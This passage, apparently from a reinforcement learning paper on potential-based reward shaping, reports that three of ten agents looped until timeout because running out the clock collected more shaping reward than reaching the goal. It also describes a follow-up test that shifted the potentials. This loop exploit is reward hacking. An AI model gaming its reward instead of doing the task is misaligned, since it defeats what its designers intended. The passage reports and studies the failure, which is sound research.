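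The shortest-path potential has a low average in the last row of the table because three of the ten agents went round in loops and never learned the task. The other seven learned it well. In the three failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). With a negative potential, matched shaping gives a small positive reward for every step spent away from the goal, and these rewards add up over 324 steps.

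To test whether those positive shaping rewards caused the loops, the researchers added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turned the rewards into small penalties. Two of ten new agents still never learned the task, and average success was about the same at 61%, so the positive rewards alone don't explain the failures. The researchers suggest two other possible causes, which they didn't test. The part of the agent that estimates values may be unable to learn the effect of a potential that depends on a position it can't observe, or the code that rescales rewards during training may distort the shaping.
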